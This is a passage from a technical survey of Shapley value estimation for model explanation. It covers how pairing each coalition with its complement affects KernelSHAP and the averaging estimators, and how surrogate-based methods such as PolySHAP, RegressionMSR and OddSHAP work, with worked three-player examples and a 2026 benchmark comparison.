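| 1 and 23 | 6 and 6 | 0 and 0 | 6 |
| 2 and 13 | 0 and 6 | −3 and 3 | 3 |
| 3 and 12 | 0 and 12 | −6 and 6 | 6 |

**The even part contributes nothing to any Shapley value.** If S contains i, the coefficient of v(S) in the formula for φᵢ is (s − 1)!(n − s)!/n!. The complement of S has n − s members and does not contain i, so its coefficient is −(n − s)!(s − 1)!/n!. These coefficients are equal and opposite, so φᵢ depends on each pair only through v(S) − v(complement). In an even game every such difference is zero, and so is every Shapley value. By additivity, the Shapley values of v are those of its odd part.

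Earlier work, including a 2023 thesis by Wendler, had found the same fact in another form. The connection with pairing was new in 2026. The fact also explains why it helps to sample an ordering with its reverse. In an even game, a player's marginal contributions in the two orderings are exact opposites, so their average is zero.

**Pairing separates the regression into two problems.** Let g be the fitted function, and split the error v − g at coalition S into an odd part o and an even part h. The error is o + h at S and −o + h at the complement. The two coalitions have equal weight, and their squared errors add up to

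(o + h)² + (−o + h)² = 2o² + 2h²

The product of o and h has disappeared, so the objective is one sum that depends only on the odd parts of v and g, plus another that depends only on their even parts. The regression can minimise each sum independently.

The even part of an additive function is a constant. The values of the empty and full coalitions fix it at (v(none) + v(all))/2, so the credits only have to fit the odd part of v. The products of odd and even parts cancel over the full set of coalitions, but not in a random sample without pairing, so there the even part of v can shift the credits.

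In the running game, the odd part is additive. It starts at −9 and adds 9, 6 or 3 for each player present, so the additive fit reproduces it exactly. In the full regression, each coalition had the same residual as its complement, so the misfit is entirely even. This misfit gives unpaired KernelSHAP a mean squared error of about 108/m, which pairing eliminates.

With paired sampling, a first-degree polynomial fit gives the same Shapley values as a second-degree fit, a third-degree fit the same as a fourth-degree fit, and so on. A polynomial of degree k is a weighted sum of products, each multiplying the values of up to k different players, where a player's value is −1 if present and 1 if absent. Switching to the complement reverses the sign of every value, so a product is odd (it changes sign) if it includes an odd number of players and even (it stays the same) otherwise. If k is odd, raising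 the degree to k + 1 adds only even products, which don't affect the fit to the odd part of the function, and only the odd part determines the Shapley values.

Mayer and Wüthrich suggested testing whether a game has interactions of at most two players by checking that paired KernelSHAP gives the same answer for every sufficient set of pairs. The same argument shows that this is a mistake, because the test can only detect whether the odd part of the game is additive. For example, in a four-player game, let v be 1 for coalitions with an even number of members and 0 for the rest. Every coalition has the same value as its complement, so every paired sample returns credits of zero and the game passes, although it contains a four-player interaction.

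### When pairing loses

Pairing a coalition with its complement takes two evaluations but gives the regression only one equation for the Shapley values, so a budget of m evaluations gives m/2 independent observations. Mayer and Wüthrich state that pairing never increases the variance, but their proposition compares k pairs with k single coalitions, which need only half as many evaluations.

Their covariance formulas also allow a comparison at equal budgets. Suppose that the odd and even residuals contribute O/m and E/m to the mean squared error of unpaired KernelSHAP in a large sample. Pairing removes the even contribution and doubles the odd one, so the error changes from (O + E)/m to 2O/m. Pairing helps if E is larger than O. The following three-player games show the range:

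| Game | Unpaired | Paired |
|---|---|---|
| Running game | 108/m | 0 |
| Grand coalition worth 6, all others 0 | 60/m | 12/m |
| Majority vote, 1 for a win and 0 for a loss | 0.67/m | 1.33/m |

In the second game, pairing helps despite a three-player interaction. In the third game, a coalition wins exactly when its complement loses, so evaluating the complement adds no information. The same is true of any weighted majority game without ties. The Electoral College is such a game apart from its rare ties, and pairing orderings helped little there too.

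For the averaging estimators, Li and colleagues derived an exact condition. Without any subtraction, pairing lowers the mean squared error of unbiased KernelSHAP under the square-root sampling rule if and only if

n D × (average of v(S) × v(complement)) + Σ (φᵢ − Δ/n)² > 0

where D is the constant from their budget bound. If v never changes sign, as with predicted probabilities, the left side cannot be negative and pairing does no harm. In their experiments, pairing helped when v was always positive but sometimes increased the error when v took both signs, as the formula predicted.

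Adalina subtracts the average value of the sampled coalitions, so in large samples the average product in the condition becomes a covariance. This covariance is often negative because a large coalition has a small complement and v tends to rise with the number of players. In the running game, n D is 6, the covariance is −13 and the sum of squares is 18, so the left side of the condition is −60. Pairing therefore raises the error from 84/m to 144/m.

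Pairing helps KernelSHAP in the same game because KernelSHAP's residuals are entirely even. An averaging estimator also has error from the additive part of v. That part is odd apart from a constant, so pairing cannot remove this error and leaves fewer independent draws to average it out.

Adding pairs to Adalina also disables its correction. A player's multipliers for a coalition and its complement are equal and opposite, so the constant Adalina subtracts cancels within each pair. Li and colleagues suggest applying Adalina to the odd part of v instead, with half as many sampled coalitions. But the odd part averages zero over all coalitions, so Adalina has little to subtract.

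For regression, the best evidence on trained models comes from tests of OddSHAP, an estimator that adds selected interactions to the fit. Fumagalli and colleagues tested it with and without pairing, and with either all interactions or only those among an odd number of players. With 10,000 evaluations, both unpaired versions had larger errors than the paired ones on every data set they reported. The unpaired version with only odd interactions did worst, probably because it had no terms for the even part of v and no pairing to cancel it. Allowing even interactions made the paired version slightly less accurate, because they took places in the model that useful odd interactions could have filled.

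These results make pairing a sensible default for regression, but Fumagalli and colleagues say that it is not guaranteed to do better than independent sampling. As a rough check, an analyst with a paired sample can compute each pair's even residual, which is half the difference between v(S) + v(complement) and v(none) + v(all). If these residuals are small compared with the odd residuals from the fit, independent coalitions would probably have given more accurate estimates for the same number of evaluations.

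## Fitting polynomials and trees instead of a linear function, 2025 to 2026

KernelSHAP fits an additive function to the sampled values of v and returns the function's coefficients, which are also its Shapley values. Paired sampling removes the error from the even part of v, but interactions among three or more players still cause sampling error because an additive function cannot reproduce them.

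Several estimators from 2025 and 2026 keep the two steps but replace the additive function with a richer surrogate, whose exact Shapley values must be quick to compute. Polynomials meet this requirement, as do sums of decision trees, whose Shapley values TreeSHAP computes quickly. Computing the surrogate's Shapley values takes no further evaluations of v, so all m evaluations can be used to make the surrogate accurate.

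### Polynomials with interaction terms

PolySHAP extends KernelSHAP's additive function with terms for groups of players. A group's term adds its coefficient to the value of every coalition that contains the whole group. For example, the running game is a polynomial with terms for player 1, the pair 12 and the pair 23, each with coefficient 6.

To convert a polynomial to Shapley values, one divides each term's coefficient equally among the members of its group. This gives (9, 6, 3) for the running example.

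The regression is otherwise the same as KernelSHAP's, with the Shapley kernel as weights and the constraint that all coefficients add up to Δ. The earlier sample of {1}, {2}, {3} and {1, 2}, with values 6, 0, 0 and 12, shows the effect of the extra terms:

| Pairs included | Fitted polynomial | Shapley estimate | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (KernelSHAP) | 9.6x₁ + 3.6x₂ + 4.8x₃ | (9.6, 3.6, 4.8) | 9.36 |
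| 12 | 6x₁ + 3x₃ + 9x₁x₂ | (10.5, 4.5, 3) | 4.5 |
| 12 and 23 | 6x₁ + 6x₁x₂ + 6x₂x₃ | (9, 6, 3) | 0 |
| 12, 13 and 23 | no unique solution | – | – |

The fit is exact when the polynomial includes only the right two pairs. When it includes all three, it has five free coefficients, and the four sampled coalitions don't determine how to divide the remaining value between pairs 13 and 23. Adding terms therefore helps only if they are the right ones or the sample is large enough to estimate them all.

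In the paper that introduced PolySHAP, Fumagalli and colleagues proved that the estimates are consistent for any choice of interaction terms, including one that leaves out interactions the game has. Suppose we fit the running game with the single players and the pair 12 only, using all six intermediate coalitions. The result is

4.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ + 3x₃ + 9x₁x₂

Every coefficient differs from the true one, but the Shapley values are (4.5 + 4.5, 1.5 + 4.5, 3) = (9, 6, 3).

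The polynomials with the correct total form a flat surface that contains a smaller one, formed by the additive functions with that total. Projecting v onto the larger surface gives the fitted polynomial, and projecting that polynomial onto the smaller surface gives the same point as projecting v there directly. By the 1988 theorem, projecting either function onto the smaller surface gives its Shapley values, so the polynomial and v have the same Shapley values.

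The idea of fitting interactions is a few years older. Pelegrina, Duarte and Grabisch (2022), in *A k-additive Choquet integral-based approach to approximate the SHAP values*, used k-additive games, which have no interactions among more than k players. A 2-additive game with 20 players has 210 parameters instead of more than a million. Their regression solves directly for the Shapley values and an index for each interaction, so no conversion is necessary. In their experiments, this took fewer evaluations than KernelSHAP. Later work proved convergence to the Shapley values for k = 2 and k = 3. Fumagalli and colleagues extended the proof to every k, although they recommend PolySHAP in practice.

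### The number of terms

The regression in PolySHAP takes about m times the square of the number of terms in steps, and it needs more coalitions than terms. With 100 players, there are 100 terms for single players, 5,050 after adding all pairs, and 166,750 after also adding all groups of three. At the same budget, the fit with pairs would take about 2,550 times as many steps as KernelSHAP's, and the fit that also includes groups of three would take about 2.8 million times as many. Musco and Witter's guarantee for leverage score sampling also applies, but with the number of terms in place of n, so the required budget grows with the number of terms.

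Under paired sampling, adding pairs of players to the fit has no benefit, because KernelSHAP gives the same answer without them. Groups of three are the smallest that help, but there are too many to include them all. Fumagalli and colleagues therefore also tested fits with only some of them, either half or a number that grows slightly faster than n. For 101 players, the second option includes about 1,200 of the 166,650 possible groups of three.

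The PolySHAP tests covered 15 value functions with 8 to 101 players and 30 predictions for each. With paired sampling, the full third-degree fit was the most accurate method on five tabular data sets with 8 to 30 features. With 60 or more features, only a small share of the groups fits within the budget, and the gains over KernelSHAP were modest. PolySHAP did not identify which groups matter, but boosted trees can.

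### Surrogates made of trees or Fourier terms

A tree surrogate is an ensemble of boosted trees trained on sampled coalitions to predict v(S) from S, encoded as a row of n ones and zeros. Interventional TreeSHAP computes the surrogate's Shapley values exactly, because they are its baseline Shapley values for an input of all ones and a baseline of all zeros. Training splits each tree on the players that improve its predictions, so nobody has to list the possible interactions in advance.

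A Fourier surrogate is a polynomial in different variables. Let zᵢ be −1 if player i is present and 1 if not, as in the proof about odd and even degrees. In these variables, the running game is

6 − 4.5z₁ − 3z₂ − 1.5z₃ + 1.5z₁z₂ + 1.5z₂z₃

and the Shapley values follow from the rule

φᵢ = −2 × the sum of (coefficient / number of players in the product)

where the sum runs over the products that include player i and an odd number of players in total. Here only the first three products count, and they give (9, 6, 3).

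Two methods from 2025 assume that a few Fourier products account for most of v. FourierSHAP, by Gorji, Amrollahi and Krause, fits a series with few products. ProxySPEX, by Landon Butler and co-authors, trains boosted trees, then extracts their largest Fourier coefficients. According to Fumagalli and colleagues, ProxySPEX is more accurate than KernelSHAP at budgets below 5n and about as accurate at larger ones.

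These surrogates can give wrong Shapley values at any budget. For example, in a three-player game where the grand coalition is worth 6 and every other coalition 0, each Shapley value is 2. The game's Fourier series has eight products, including the constant, each with a coefficient of 0.75 or −0.75. If the surrogate leaves out the product of all three players, the remaining coefficients give each player 1.5, even if they are exact. Trees that each split on only one player have the same problem because their sum is an additive function. The best unweighted additive fit to all eight coalitions is −1.5 plus 1.5 for each player in the coalition, which again gives each player 1.5.

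KernelSHAP also fits an additive function to this game, but it returns the correct value of 2 when it uses all coalitions. Its consistency comes from the efficiency constraint and the Shapley kernel, neither of which ordinary tree training uses. A richer surrogate may start much closer to v but never reach the correct Shapley values.

### Estimating the residual

RegressionMSR, which Witter, Liu and Musco published in 2025, corrects this error. By additivity, for any surrogate h,

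φ(v) = φ(h) + φ(v − h)

The method computes the first part exactly from the trees and estimates the second by maximum sample reuse, applied to the residuals v(S) − h(S) instead of the raw values. In the three-player example, the additive surrogate leaves residuals of 1.5, 0, −1.5 and 3 for coalitions of 0, 1, 2 and 3 players. The players are interchangeable, so each has a Shapley value of (3 − 1.5)/3 = 0.5 in the residual game. Adding the surrogate's Shapley value of 1.5 gives each player's Shapley value in the original game, 2.

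RegressionMSR has to compute the residuals on coalitions that the trees did not train on. A flexible ensemble can fit its training values almost perfectly, leaving residuals close to zero there, so the correction disappears. The method therefore uses cross-fitting. It trains the trees on one part of the sample and computes residuals on another, then swaps their roles and averages the results.

RegressionMSR's sampling distribution also suits tree training. As Li and colleagues point out, it is effectively the square-root rule, except that it also draws the empty and grand coalitions. Under this rule, the squares of the multipliers that turn a residual into credits add up to the same total for every coalition. The error therefore depends on the unweighted average of the squared residuals, which ordinary tree training minimises.

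### Why a closer surrogate lowers the error

The error analysis by Liu and colleagues also covers these estimators. If q(S) is the probability of drawing coalition S and cᵢ(S) is the coefficient of v(S) in the formula for φᵢ, the main part of the mean squared error is

(1/m) × Σ variance of [ cᵢ(S)/q(S) × ( v(S) − h(S) ) ]

where the sum runs over the players. For RegressionMSR, h is the surrogate the method trains. For KernelSHAP and PolySHAP, it is the function that the regression would return if it used every coalition. In the running game, with coalitions drawn in proportion to the Shapley kernel and without pairing, the formula gives:

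| Surrogate h | Average squared residual | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Zero (unbiased KernelSHAP) | 42 | 234/m |
| Best additive function (KernelSHAP) | 18 | 108/m |
| Best additive function plus pair 12 | 4.5 | 27/m |
| With pairs 12 and 23 | 0 | 0 |

Adding one pair reduces the error to a quarter of KernelSHAP's, although the game contains another interaction that the surrogate misses.

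The formula leaves out the error from learning h from the sample, which matters when h has many coefficients and m is small. Liu and colleagues observed this in their estimator, EASE, which they tested with a simple surrogate and with a richer one that lets each player's effect vary with coalition size. The richer surrogate was generally better for Shapley values with 40 players, but the simple one was better with 80 and 160 players and fewer evaluations per player.

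### How OddSHAP chooses its terms

OddSHAP combines the two approaches, using trees to find the important interactions and a constrained regression to estimate them. It also exploits the fact that only the odd part of v affects the Shapley values, so it ignores products of an even number of players. For a budget of m evaluations, it works as follows:

1. Draw coalitions without replacement, with all sizes equally likely, and evaluate each one together with its complement.
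2. Train boosted trees on the sampled values. If m is less than 10n, return the trees' Shapley values and stop.
3. Convert the trees to a Fourier series. Among the products of three, five or any larger odd number of players, keep the m/10 − n products with the largest coefficients.
4. For each pair of coalitions, compute the odd part of v.
5. Fit the odd part by least squares, weighted by the Shapley kernel, using the n single players and the selected products. The coefficients must add up to −Δ/2, which makes the credits add up to Δ.
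6. Convert the coefficients to Shapley values by the Fourier rule.

The trees only select the products, and the regression estimates all coefficients from scratch. If the trees miss an important interaction, the estimate is less accurate, but it still converges to the true Shapley values as the budget approaches 2ⁿ.

For a model with 101 features and 11,126 evaluations, step 3 keeps 1,012 products. The regression then has 1,113 unknowns to estimate from 5,563 pairs of coalitions. A regression with every group of three features would have more than 166,000 unknowns.

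Fumagalli and colleagues also tested OddSHAP with other numbers of products. With 10,000 evaluations and about 1,000 unknowns, its error was at most a sixth of LeverageSHAP's on every value function, and about 1/62 of LeverageSHAP's on the breast cancer data. With 5,000 unknowns, the fit became less accurate again. This is expected because 10,000 evaluations provide only 5,000 pairs, and a regression with as many unknowns as observations also fits the sampling noise. The tree settings mattered little as long as the trees could be at least five splits deep.

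The regression takes about (m/10)² × m/2 steps, so doubling the budget multiplies its running time by eight. Above 10,000 evaluations, it accounts for nearly all of OddSHAP's own computation, and Fumagalli and colleagues recommend limiting the number of products at large budgets. For most models, evaluating v still takes longer. Even when they assumed only a millisecond per evaluation, comparing OddSHAP with other methods at equal total running time gave much the same results as comparing them at equal budgets.

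### The 2026 benchmark

The same paper compares OddSHAP with estimators from most of the families that do not need to know the model's form. It uses eight value functions and 30 predictions for each:

- DistilBERT, a small language model, which classifies film reviews as positive or negative from excerpts of 14 tokens (words or parts of words).
- A vision transformer that classifies photographs divided into 16 patches.
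- Six boosted-tree models with 15 to 101 features, four trained on real data and two on synthetic data.

The table gives each estimator's average rank over the eight functions with about 100n evaluations, along with its mean squared error on the language model and on the largest tree model, which predicts crime rates from 101 features:

| Estimator | Average rank | Error on DistilBERT (× 10⁻⁵) | Error on crime data |
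|---|---|---|---|
| OddSHAP | 1.50 | 4.6 | 0.13 |
| RegressionMSR | 2.62 | 3.1 | 0.56 |
| LeverageSHAP | 3.25 | 7.7 | 0.75 |
| Boosted trees without correction | 5.00 | 36 | 5.3 |
| Permutation sampling | 5.62 | 62 | 2.7 |
| SVARM | 6.75 | 37 | 15 |
| Unbiased KernelSHAP | 7.75 | 75 | 36 |
| FourierSHAP | 9.12 | 1,900 | 190 |

The method in the fourth row uses the same trees as RegressionMSR but does not estimate the residual. Its error was 1.4 to 12 times RegressionMSR's on the eight functions, so estimating the residual is worthwhile even when the surrogate is good.

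A few difficult predictions strongly affect the average errors on the crime data. LeverageSHAP had a lower median error (0.27) than RegressionMSR (0.36). OddSHAP had the lowest average and median errors, with a median of 0.084.

OddSHAP had the lowest error on the four functions with 60 or more players, at most a quarter of the next-best method's error. It came second on the other four, behind RegressionMSR on both neural networks, a third-degree PolySHAP on the real-estate model, and a factorial design (a method with a fixed set of coalitions) on the breast cancer model. The paper's table has no results for PolySHAP or factorial designs on the four large functions, so OddSHAP ranks first there without being compared with two of its strongest competitors.

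The choice of models probably favours OddSHAP too. Six of the eight are tree ensembles, which a tree surrogate tends to imitate well. Fumagalli and colleagues made the same point about RegressionMSR when they tested PolySHAP. An analyst with access to a tree ensemble can use TreeSHAP and doesn't need an estimator. On the two neural networks, where an estimator would be more useful, OddSHAP was clearly better than LeverageSHAP but not better than RegressionMSR.

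The ranking also depends on the budget. Below 10n evaluations, OddSHAP is just the uncorrected tree surrogate, and Fumagalli and colleagues found it about as accurate as RegressionMSR or LeverageSHAP. Its advantage on the larger functions appears only above that threshold, which is 1,010 evaluations for the crime data.

As in most such papers, the people who designed the method also designed the test. R. Teal Witter co-wrote the OddSHAP, PolySHAP, RegressionMSR and LeverageSHAP papers, so the leading estimators largely come from overlapping groups. This overlap makes the comparison less likely to use weak versions of competing methods, but it does not replace independent tests.

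### Factorial designs

In statistics, a factorial design fixes in advance which combinations of factors an experiment will test, so that their effects can be separated with few trials. Zhou, Mee, Hamers and Zheng applied the idea to Shapley values in 2025. Their method evaluates a fixed set of coalitions, whose number grows in proportion to n², and assumes that there are no interactions among five or more players. Products of an even number of the players' ±1 variables do not affect the Shapley values, so the method only has to estimate the terms for single players and groups of three.

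For tree ensembles, this assumption is nearly right. Fumagalli and colleagues report that the design was more accurate than OddSHAP at similar budgets on four of the six tree models and about equally accurate on the other two. On the breast cancer model, its error was less than a sixth of OddSHAP's. The result for the real-estate model is less clear, because OddSHAP has the lower error in the paper's table for about 100n evaluations.

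The design did badly on the neural networks. Its error was about 35 times OddSHAP's on DistilBERT and 41 times OddSHAP's on the vision transformer, and permutation sampling was more accurate on both. To find out why, Fumagalli and colleagues estimated the Fourier coefficients of each value function from 100,000 evaluations, grouped them by the number of players in the product, and summed the squares in each group. Products of more than five players accounted for almost none of the total in the tree models but a substantial share in the neural networks.

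Zhou and co-authors also proposed a version that uses extra samples to correct the bias. It reduced the error on the vision transformer by a factor of about eight but made the estimates worse on almost all the other functions. The factorial design is therefore a good choice only when the analyst has strong reason to expect small interactions. The analyst also cannot reduce its budget below n² evaluations.

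### Tests by another group

Liu and colleagues, a different group who thank Witter for advice on benchmarking, ran separate comparisons to test EASE. After its pilot sample, EASE corrects a surrogate with cross-fitted residuals, as RegressionMSR does. The paper lists RegressionMSR and PolySHAP among the estimators for its synthetic games, but not OddSHAP, so the two benchmarks do not establish whether EASE or OddSHAP is more accurate.

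The synthetic games had 40 players, with interactions among as many as all 40, and Liu and colleagues controlled how much of the variation came from single players and pairs. EASE and RegressionMSR used the same additive surrogate, so they differed only in how they chose coalitions and fitted the surrogate. EASE's advantage was largest when single players and pairs accounted for a quarter of the variation, and it narrowed when they accounted for half or three-quarters. This fits the error formula, because sampling the residuals better helps little when the surrogate leaves them small.

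They also tested six problems with real data. In two of them, the players were the 50 US states, and v(S) measured how well a model trained on 500 people from each state in S predicted incomes in Pennsylvania. No exact method exists for this game, so the reference values came from a separate run with 200,000 evaluations. The other four were to explain predictions by a vision transformer and three random forests.

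EASE with a simple surrogate had the lowest error over most of the budget range, up to 200n evaluations. The gains were clearest for the two state problems and the vision transformer. For the random forests, RegressionMSR had nearly as low an error. Evaluating v took most of the running time, so the extra computation for EASE added little.

### From short texts to long prompts

DistilBERT is the only language model in these benchmarks. Its inputs have 14 tokens and therefore only 16,384 coalitions, so Fumagalli and colleagues obtained the true Shapley values by evaluating every coalition. Good results on such short excerpts do not show how the estimators would perform on a long prompt for a model that generates text.

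The number of model runs would be a problem in any case. If the players are the 1,000 tokens of a prompt, OddSHAP needs more than 10,000 runs before it can include a single interaction. With 100n evaluations, as in the benchmark, each explanation would take 100,000 runs and a regression with 10,000 unknowns. Using sentences or paragraphs as players would reduce both the runs and the unknowns, but the explanation would be coarser.

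Both neural networks had large interactions, which is a further reason for caution. If language models in general have many interactions among five or more tokens, a surrogate with a limited number of terms will leave larger residuals for them than for tree ensembles. A correction such as RegressionMSR's would then matter more but also need more evaluations to reach the same accuracy.
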